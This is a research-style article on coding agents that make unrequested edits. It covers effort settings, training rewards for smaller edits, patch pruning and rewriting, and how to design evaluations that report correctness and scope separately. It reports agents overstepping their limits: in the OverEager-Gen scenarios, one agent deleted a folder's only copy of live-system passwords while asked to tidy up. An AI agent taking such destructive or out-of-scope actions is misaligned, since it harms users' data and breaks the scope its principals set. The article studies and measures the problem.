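Benchmark scores give a rough idea of how many correct fixes are lost at lower effort. Opus 5, for example, scored 11 points lower on DeepSWE at low effort than at max. Lower effort can also remove a safeguard against over-editing, since Claude Opus 4.8 was far less likely to inspect its finished changes at low effort than at xhigh.

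Telling an agent to preserve the original code may be a better first step than lowering its effort setting, which gives up the benefits of higher effort. In Zhu and colleagues' results, this instruction nearly halved GPT-5.5's average excess edit at high effort, while changing the amount of reasoning had no consistent effect across models. The test covered only short functions.

Turning off thinking is a worse option. Anthropic says that for most tasks, Opus 5 does better with thinking on at low effort than with thinking off at a similar cost. With thinking off, it also occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the harness never runs the call.

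### Training models to make smaller edits

A developer has to include a scope instruction in every session, but training could make restraint the default. The two main approaches are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example repairs, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own repairs and learns from their scores.

Zhu and colleagues compared these approaches on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using 4,141 programs with planted bugs. Their reinforcement learning used this reward:

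- working repair: 0.1 − excess edit distance
- failed repair: −0.2

A perfect fix scores 0.1. The earlier repair that added a type guard had an excess of about 0.11, so it would score about −0.01. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a broken one, which is a severe penalty if the task needed a longer edit.

They also tried two ways of training the model on its own repairs. Supervised fine-tuning used its three smallest working repairs for each program. Preference training taught it to favour the smallest working repair over the largest. They tested each trained model on familiar types of bug, on 20 new types, and on LiveCodeBench, a general coding benchmark where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

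| Training method | Familiar bugs repaired | New bugs repaired | Excess edit on new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, true fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training on the true fixes mostly taught the model to undo the kinds of bug it had seen. The model repaired fewer than half of the new ones and lost much of its general coding ability. Reinforcement learning repaired about as many new bugs as the other two methods, with roughly half the excess editing, and did not reduce LiveCodeBench performance.

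Training a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model, gave nearly the same result. This suggests that the training changes the model's editing habits more than it teaches a new skill. The restraint also carried over to real Java bugs, where excess editing fell from 0.114 to 0.060. The model fixed about as many bugs as before (7.0% compared with 7.4%), but both rates are very low.

Ke and colleagues designed a gentler reward. For each bug, the model writes a group of repairs. An incorrect repair gets 0, and a correct one gets:

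reward = 1 − β × σ(z)

Here, z is how many standard deviations the repair's edit size is above the average for the correct repairs in the group. The function σ converts z to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the main setting, β was 0.05 and the penalty applied only when at least 80% of the repairs in the group were correct. A correct repair of average size then scores 0.975, and one that is a standard deviation larger scores about 0.963. Even the largest correct repair gets more than 0.95, so it always scores higher than an incorrect one.

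This reward doesn't require a known smallest fix, which makes it easier to use on real bugs. But it only compares repairs with one another, so if every repair in the group is bloated, the least bloated one still gets the highest reward.

Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for correctness alone had made its edits larger. With the edit-aware reward, the share of its Python repairs that were correct rose from 86% to 91%, and the share that were both correct and no larger than the true fix rose from 61% to 82%. On Verilog, the first share rose from 57% to 69% and the second from 37% to 68%. The Verilog gains may be less general than they look, because the training and test programs came from the same dataset. Strengthening the penalty by raising β to 0.25 lowered the two Python figures to 89% and 78%.

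Supervised training can also work if it emphasises what to keep. The method in *PAFT* compares each broken program with its fix, finds the tokens they share, and gives those tokens extra weight:

loss = Σ(wₜ × ℓₜ) ÷ Σwₜ

The term ℓₜ is large when the model gives the correct token t a low probability. The weight wₜ is 2 for tokens that the fix keeps from the broken program and 1 for all others, so mistakes in copying unchanged code count double.

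These are the results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on real Java bugs:

| Version | Bugs fixed at first attempt | Average edit, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.8% | 143 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 6.1% | 94 |
| Full *PAFT* method, shared tokens weighted 1 | 8.3% | 111 |
| Full *PAFT* method, shared tokens weighted 2 | 10.1% | 81 |
| Full *PAFT* method, shared tokens weighted 4 | 8.2% | 107 |

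Doubling the weight on shared tokens led to more fixes and smaller edits, but doubling it again undid most of the gain. The researchers think the model then favoured copying so strongly that it learned less about making the repair.

These studies trained models with at most 14 billion parameters and tested them on single functions or files, so they don't show how training would affect a large model that chooses which files to edit. Goel and colleagues suggest adapting the approach to agents by removing unneeded code from example runs before training on them. They found that agents write most unneeded code as part of the fix, so changing the training examples may work better than changing the debugging process.

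### Cleaning up the finished patch

Another option is to let the agent finish and then remove any edits the task didn't need. Precision and recall measure how well this works. Precision is the share of removed edits that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded edits that were removed. Suppose a patch has ten edits, six of which the task needs. A cautious tool that removes two unneeded edits and one needed edit has 67% precision (2/3) and 50% recall (2/4). A more aggressive tool that removes three unneeded edits and three needed ones has a higher recall of 75%, but its precision is only 50% and it deletes half of the needed edits.

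Goel and colleagues tried three methods on patches that had resolved their SWE-bench Verified tasks:

- **Self-audit:** the same model, or a closely related one, has to justify each block of the patch and drop any block it can't justify.
- **Pruning:** a program removes one block at a time and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests still pass.
- **Early stopping:** the patch includes only what the agent had written when its own tests first passed.

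They graded the removals with their strengthened oracle, which also counts untested code as needed if the developer's version behaves the same way.

| | Self-audit | Pruning | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 6,345 | 2,495 | 3,031 |
| Code blocks removed | 9% | 17% | 2% |
| Precision | 66% | 46% | not reported |
| Recall | 36% | 67% | not reported |
| Necessity precision of code | 0.924 → 0.944 | 0.936 → 0.975 | 0.700 → 0.710 |
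| Patches that still work | 98.2% | 89.1% | 97.3% |

The methods covered different sets of patches, so the changes in necessity precision are more informative than the starting values.

The self-audit suggests that models can partly recognise their own unrequested changes. Among blocks that the hidden tests didn't need, the models dropped 41% of those that changed behaviour the developer had left alone, but only 15% of those that matched the developer's behaviour. Breakage was low at 1.8%, but the audit changed only 1,540 patches. If the 1.8% is a share of all audited patches, about 7% of the changed ones broke.

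Pruning removed nearly twice the share of unneeded code, but it broke 11% of the patches. At that rate, an agent that resolved 80% of its tasks would resolve 71% after pruning. Most of the wrongly removed code handled behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the repository's tests covered. Pruning could also be applied to only 37% of the patches, because the rest lacked a separate test command or had tests that didn't pass reliably.

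Mathai and colleagues' similar method broke far fewer patches, but it made most of them no shorter.

Early stopping achieved little because most of the unneeded code was already there when the tests first passed. Agents changed 2,939 patches after that point that would have worked without the later changes. Only 208 of these had further changes to the source code. In 1,472, the agent changed only tests, documentation or configuration, and in the other 1,259 the later edits cancelled out. Stopping early might save time, but it would also discard some useful tests.

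A harness could show the developer the blocks that an audit or pruning run flags and let them decide what to delete, instead of deleting the blocks automatically. With a false alarm, the developer would then spend some time on review instead of losing a working fix.

### Rewriting the patch

Removing whole blocks from a patch can't shorten a block that contains the fix. Opus 5's 34 lines would be an example if they form one block with the corrected character. Luo and colleagues built a tool called RECAP that can shorten such a block by having a model rewrite the patch. It gives the model the bug report, the relevant code and the finished patch, and asks for a more concise version. In one example, it replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks with a single loop.

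The model is a version of Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues trained it on 5,540 examples, most of which paired a concise developer patch with a longer version that another language model had written. They used it to rewrite patches from four repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. The patches changed an average of 242% more lines than the developers' patches before the rewrite and 4% more afterwards.

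RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had worked, or about 7%, and repaired 121 that had failed, for a net gain of 28 resolved tasks. Some of those repairs may have come from memory, since the Qwen model could have seen the public fixes for these tasks during its original training.

When a language model chose which patches to rewrite, the number broken by rewriting fell to 74. Another version broke none because it kept only rewrites that passed the benchmark's tests, which a developer fixing a new bug wouldn't have.

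Asking a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to shorten the patches was less reliable. The patches became much smaller, but each system resolved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. So an instruction can shrink a finished repository patch, but the shorter patch may no longer work.

After supervised fine-tuning alone, RECAP resolved an average of 276 out of 500 tasks, compared with 293 for the original Qwen model. Training it to prefer the developers' patches over its own attempts raised the average to 332.

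### The risk of overcorrection

Most of these methods judge an edit by its size or by whether tests fail without it, and both criteria can count against a correct fix when the same bug exists in two places. Suppose an agent corrects the 29 February bug in two parsers, but only the first has a test. Pruning would remove the second correction, and a reward for small edits would favour a patch that fixed only the first parser. Either patch could fail FrontierCode 2.0's thoroughness criteria. The self-audit in Goel and colleagues' study made this kind of mistake, dropping 15% of the untested blocks that matched the developer's behaviour.

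Too much restraint can also lead to duplicated code, as when Claude Opus 4.5 copied a function in Orlanski's circuit example instead of extending it. Training that rewards small edits could encourage this, but the training studies tested short repairs, not projects that an agent has to keep extending.

Agents are also likely to omit tests, because leaving them out is an easy way to shorten a patch. In Goel and colleagues' experiment with artificial bugs, tests that agents had added or strengthened caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed.

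Luo and colleagues' refiner is especially likely to remove tests. Most of its training examples came from SWE-bench, which stores the developers' tests separately from their patches, so the patches it learned to imitate contain no tests. Luo and colleagues don't report how many tests it removed.

Users can avoid some of these problems by listing the extra work they want in the scope instruction. For example, they could ask the agent to fix the same fault wherever it occurs, add the tests that the project requires, and report anything else without changing it. A blunt request to change as little as possible might discourage all three. Anthropic warns of a similar effect in code review, where Opus 5 may take an instruction to "be conservative" literally and report fewer bugs. None of these studies compared a blunt instruction with one that lists exceptions.

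## How should a coding evaluation measure effort and unrequested edits together?

Anyone who tells an agent to limit its edits, or lowers its effort setting, needs to know whether it still fixes the bug and whether it now leaves the rest of the code alone. Most benchmarks measure only the fix. A better evaluation would report correctness and scope separately at every effort setting, over repeated runs, using prompts that don't tell the agent to limit its edits. FrontierCode comes closest, but its 100 Main tasks are too few to reliably detect a difference of two or three points between settings.

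### One score or two

FrontierCode gives a patch zero if it fails any blocker, whether the fix is wrong or the patch breaks a scope limit. There is a good argument for combining correctness and scope this way, because a maintainer accepts or rejects the whole patch. Scope also means little by itself, since an empty patch contains no unrequested edits.

The drawback is that nobody can tell from a combined score why it fell, which is the problem with Opus 5's result. Separate figures would solve this at no extra cost, because the grader already has them. Here is the earlier invented example, in which a model's correct patches break scope limits more often at max effort:

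| Share of all patches | Medium | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and within scope | 57% | 54% |
| Correct but out of scope | 3% | 12% |
| Wrong | 40% | 34% |

The first row is the combined score. The other two rows show that the model fixed more bugs at max effort, but over-editing cancelled out the gain.

Separate scores can also mislead if the scope score covers only correct patches. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks at medium effort, and three of the 60 patches go out of scope, which is 5%. At max effort it solves the same 60 tasks, again with three patches out of scope, and six harder tasks, where another three patches go out of scope. The rate rises to 6 in 66, or 9%, although nothing changed on the tasks solved at both settings. An evaluation should therefore also compare the settings on the tasks solved at both, or judge the scope of every patch, including the failed ones.

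### Deciding what is out of scope

Size limits are quick to check and always give the same result. But someone who knows the task has to set them, and a limit that flags a needless refactor may also flag an agent that fixed the same bug in a second place. Edit-distance measures have a similar weakness because the smallest fix must be known in advance.

Removal tests don't require a limit or a known fix, but they take much more computing because nearly every block needs its own test run. Goel and colleagues graded about 4.5 blocks per patch on SWE-bench Verified and 28 on DeepSWE. Removal tests also don't detect unneeded changes that can't be deleted separately, such as a rewrite that forms one block with the fix. Searching for the smallest patch is impractical in a large repository.

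With a rubric, meaning written criteria for judging a patch, a person or language model can recognize that a 34-line rewrite was unnecessary or that a second fix was welcome. But reviewers don't always agree. When two language models labelled Goel and colleagues' 80 sample blocks as required or over-edited, their agreement score was 0.63, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

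Goel and colleagues also compared automatic measures with their stand-in for human judgment, the share of a patch that lies outside every function the developer changed. The share of unneeded lines, measured by removal tests, correlated with it at 0.40, compared with 0.25 for patch size relative to the developer's and 0.21 for edit distance. A correlation of 0.40 is still too weak for removal tests to replace reviewers. A sensible compromise is to run the automatic measures on every patch and have people label a sample.

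### Tests, code and the developer baseline

If an agent writes more tests at higher effort, a combined count of test and code edits would treat the extra tests as over-editing, even in a project that requires tests. Agents edited a test file in 81.5% of the SWE-bench Verified patches that Goel and colleagues studied, and test files contained 60% of all the lines they changed. One argument for a combined count is that a reviewer has to read both tests and code.

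The better option is to report test lines separately and check whether the tests can catch bugs. Among patches with tests, 52% had tests that the agent wrote only after its last needed change to the code. The agent saw a test fail before the fix and pass afterwards in just 9%. Such tests can still be useful, since they caught 68% of Goel and colleagues' artificial bugs, compared with 46% for the existing regression tests in the same files. FrontierCode's rule that the agent's tests must fail on the old code is a simple way to filter out tests that check nothing.

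A developer baseline helps when comparing necessity precision between benchmarks, but it is less useful for judging whether agents over-edit more than people do, because the result depends on which edits count as needed. With Goel and colleagues' strengthened oracle, 12 of 18 models scored below developers and none scored above. When any change in behaviour counted as needed, 14 models scored above developers and one scored below.

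A study of effort can mostly avoid this problem by comparing a model with itself on the same tasks. But if the model handles more untested cases at max effort, a test-only oracle will count the code for those cases as unneeded, which makes max effort look worse than it is. The strengthened oracle only partly corrects this, which is another reason to have people label some of the patches.

### Which effort settings to report

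Some benchmarks test models at only one effort setting. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 very long tasks, each with a 20-hour limit, that runs every model five times at its maximum effort. This is reasonable for finding out what a model can do when cost is no concern, and running every setting would make an already expensive benchmark cost several times more. But a model that makes unrequested edits at maximum effort would look worse than the version most people use, and the results would not show that a lower setting avoids the problem.

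FrontierCode's headline figure is a model's score at its best effort setting. This is fairer to models that peak below max, and it suits developers who plan to tune the setting. Epoch AI also uses the best setting in its chart of FrontierCode 1.1, but its CursorBench data lists every level separately, with cost, tokens and steps, because each level trades score against cost and delay. Listing every level is better for studying unrequested edits, and it also lets readers compare models by the work they did instead of by level names, which mean different things for different models.

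Reporting only the best setting also makes scores too high. Suppose a model is equally good at all five effort settings, and each measured average has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The reported score is then the average with the largest upward error, and it is expected to exceed the true score by about 2.3 points (1.16 standard deviations). With three settings, the bias is about 1.7 points, so a model with five settings gains about 0.6 points over an equally good model with three.

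The label is unreliable too. If all five settings are equal, medium will come out best one time in five.

The bias is often smaller than this in practice. If one setting is 10 points better than the rest, it will nearly always win, and luck hardly matters. Errors can also be shared. When a benchmark happens to contain easy tasks, scores at every setting rise together, and picking the highest doesn't add to that part of the error. If the errors at any two settings have a correlation of *r*, the bias for five settings is:

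bias = 1.16 × 2 × √(1 − *r*)

At a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 1.6 points. An error of 2 points is also close to the worst case for FrontierCode Main.

The same bias affects leaderboards, where it is called the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that it inflated the top scores on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest estimate was for a benchmark with 81 models and only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

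Their method would also work for effort settings. An evaluator repeatedly draws a random sample smaller than the full set of tasks, finds the setting that scores highest on it, and records how far that score exceeds the same setting's score on all the tasks. The evaluator then averages these differences, scales the average down to allow for the smaller samples, and subtracts this estimate of the bias from the headline score.

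A simpler fix is to choose the best setting on half the tasks and report its score on the other half. This removes the bias but leaves fewer tasks for choosing the setting and for scoring it. When Xu and colleagues tested their correction on such splits, it cut the average error in the winning model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. An evaluator who publishes the score for every setting needs neither fix, although a reader who quotes only the highest score reintroduces the bias.

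### How many tasks and runs

Two settings should run on the same tasks, so that the evaluator can take the difference on each task and average the differences. This stops an unusually hard task from counting against only one setting. The number of tasks needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

*d* is the difference to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the per-task differences. The value 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 2-point difference and a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives about 780 tasks.

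FrontierCode Main has 100 tasks. Under the same assumptions, it could reliably detect a difference of about 5.6 points, but would have only a 17% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points. Using the full set of 150 tasks lowers the detectable difference to about 4.6 points, which is enough to show a steep decline at max effort but not a one-point gap between neighbouring settings.

More runs per task would reduce the number of tasks needed, up to a point. A standard deviation of 20 points combines chance variation between runs with real variation between tasks, since extra effort may help on one task and hurt on another. Suppose each contributes half of the variance when every task has five runs. Increasing that to 20 runs would reduce the number of tasks needed from about 780 to 490. Even unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 390, because repeating a task doesn't show how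 the model would do on other tasks.

Scores vary more between identical runs than many published comparisons allow for. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses, with two sampling settings each, ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

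Some variation remained even with the random choice of tokens turned off. In two of these runs, the model had to add a method to Django, a Python web framework, and wrote the same first 93 tokens. In one run, it then wrote a phrase about searching for the class, searched a single file, and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote a phrase about checking the source code, searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

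Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of the full benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures assume the same 500 tasks each time, so they don't account for variation between tasks. A benchmark with 100 similar tasks would need roughly 44 runs per setting to detect a 2-point difference, and FrontierCode has five runs per setting. Bjarnason and colleagues also suspect that longer runs vary more, because small differences have more time to grow. If so, max effort would need more runs than low effort, but they didn't vary effort in their study.

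*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of how a single run can mislead. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, helped by a lead of 0.300 on one of them. The guide advises teams to measure the spread of their own results before treating a gain of 2 or 3 points as real.

Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. Devstral 2, one of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 49.1% of tasks on all five attempts. An evaluation could likewise report the share of tasks on which the agent stayed within scope every time. A team that merges an agent's patches every day may care more about that figure than about the average.

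An evaluator could also spread all the runs over very few tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses a single task, with 52 runs for each pairing and a continuous measure of the result instead of pass or fail. This works well for learning how much patch size varies by chance, but one task can't show how effort affects coding in general.

### What happens when the prompt states the scope

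An evaluator also has to decide how much to tell the agent about what it may change. If the prompt lists the permitted changes, the grader has a clear rule, but the evaluation then measures whether the agent follows a stated limit, and developers rarely state one.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It introduces OverEager-Gen, a benchmark that measures out-of-scope actions on harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

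Each scenario has traps, which are exact automatic checks such as whether `.env.old` still exists. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. To see everything the agent does, Qu and colleagues record its shell commands and internal tool calls, and compare the files before and after the run.

The evaluation has 101 starting scenarios in 24 categories, with five variants of each. Before being accepted, each variant was tested with three scripted agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. The cautious script had to trigger fewer traps than the overeager one, because a scenario that catches every agent, or none, can't distinguish restrained agents from overeager ones. Of the 505 variants, 500 passed. The other five were duplicates, so the check on caution rejected none.

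The main test covers four harnesses and six models in 15 combinations, or about 7,500 runs, with confirmation prompts turned off. Before that, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in Claude Code on 76 hand-picked scenarios. Each had two prompts, identical except that one included a block stating what the user had authorised. These are the shares of runs that were overeager:

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
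|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

For GLM-4.6, that is a rise from 0 to 13 of the 76 scenarios. A benchmark that used only the first prompt would have found no problem with the model.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The 500-scenario test varied five features at once, including the wording of the request, the number of distracting files and how clearly the scenario marked the limits. GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limits and 11.8% with explicit ones, a difference of 2.6 points. The difference for MiniMax-M2.7 was 3.1 points, and neither difference is statistically significant.

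Qu and colleagues say the gap arose because the 76 scenarios were especially sensitive to the wording, so 17.1 points is an upper bound. That seems right, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The larger one compares different scenarios, about 167 in each group, so its 2.6-point estimate could easily be off by seven points in either direction. GLM-4.6 still went out of scope in 11.8% of scenarios with explicit limits, compared with none in the smaller experiment, so an explicit limit can't have had the same effect in both.

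The smaller experiment is also unstable. With a different random seed, the MiniMax runs without the scope statement had a rate of 6.6% instead of 21.1%. On the 500 scenarios, GLM-4.6's rate ranged from 11.4% to 12.8% across three seeds. Removing the statement also shortens the prompt, and a control with an unrelated paragraph of the same length would show whether length affects the rate.

The automatic judge flags too many runs as overeager. Two people labelled 50 runs and agreed on 88% of them. The judge flagged 25 of the 50, including every run the people considered overeager, but they upheld only 19 of those flags. The false alarms came mainly from one category, in which a check could succeed on an empty folder. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

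OverEager-Gen mostly measures actions such as deleting files and reading passwords, so its rates are weak evidence of how often agents refactor code unasked. Its results also depended heavily on the harness. For example, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which is more inclined to ask before continuing. Goel and colleagues found much smaller differences between harnesses when they measured unneeded code. An evaluation of unrequested edits should still keep the harness fixed, since nobody knows whether the harness would have a large or small effect on them.

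A scope statement in the prompt can hide the effect of higher effort if it keeps violations near zero at every setting. A test that always includes "change only what is necessary" might make effort look harmless, even though a developer who omits the phrase would get larger patches at max. But a test that never includes it can't measure how easily developers could fix the problem. Evaluators can measure both effects by running the same tasks with and without the phrase and reporting the results separately. Anthropic partly did this when it added a scope instruction to FrontierCode.

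### An experiment that would settle the question

Claude Opus 5 is the most useful model to test because it has the best-known drop. The experiment would run it in one fixed version of Claude Code on 300 bug fixes and small features from real repositories, at all five effort settings. Each task would have two prompts, an ordinary request and the same request with an added sentence about scope. Running each combination three times would take 9,000 runs. If they cost as much as Opus 5.5's runs on CursorBench, which average $5.31 across the five settings, the total would be about $48,000.

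Evaluators should randomize the order of the runs so that a software update or a busy server doesn't affect one setting more than another. Time limits should be long enough that agents almost never reach them. Evaluators should also record tokens, steps and cost for every run, and save copies of the code as the agent works so they can find any fix the agent later broke.

Reviewers who know the projects would then label the patches. Goel and colleagues' unused protocol is a good starting point. In it, reviewers see the request and the whole patch with one block highlighted, but not the model's name or the result of the removal test, and they mark the block as required, over-edited or unsure. They also see labels from language models first, which could influence their answers, so this evaluation should leave those labels out. It should also hide the effort setting and the test results. Longer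 comments in a patch might still reveal the setting, so reviewers should guess it at the end to check whether the blinding worked.

Labeling all 9,000 patches by hand isn't feasible, so reviewers could label one ordinary-prompt patch per task at each effort setting (1,500 patches) and 600 scope-prompt patches at medium and max effort. With two reviewers per patch and ten minutes per review, this would take 700 hours of reviewer time. The automatic measures would cover the remaining patches.

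The main result should compare medium and max effort on the share of all patches with at least one unrequested edit, using the ordinary prompt. Evaluators should commit to this comparison in advance, because five effort settings allow ten pairs and one may look significant by chance. Counting failed patches avoids the selection problem and includes cases where an unrequested edit broke the fix. If only one of the two patches has an unrequested edit on about one task in six, 300 tasks are enough to detect a rise of about 6.5 percentage points. Evaluators should score correctness separately, using tests that accept any valid solution.

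Because the evaluators choose the effort setting and keep everything else the same, a clear rise in unrequested edits at max would mean that higher effort causes them in this model. If correctness also rose, over-editing would be a convincing explanation for the drop on FrontierCode. If unrequested edits stayed level while correctness fell, Lee's explanation would be wrong for these tasks. If the rise in unrequested edits appeared only with the ordinary prompt, developers could keep the higher setting and add a sentence about scope to the prompt. Repeating the experiment with GPT-6 Astra, which did best on FrontierCode 1.1 at max, would show whether a model can over-edit more at higher effort while its benchmark score keeps rising.
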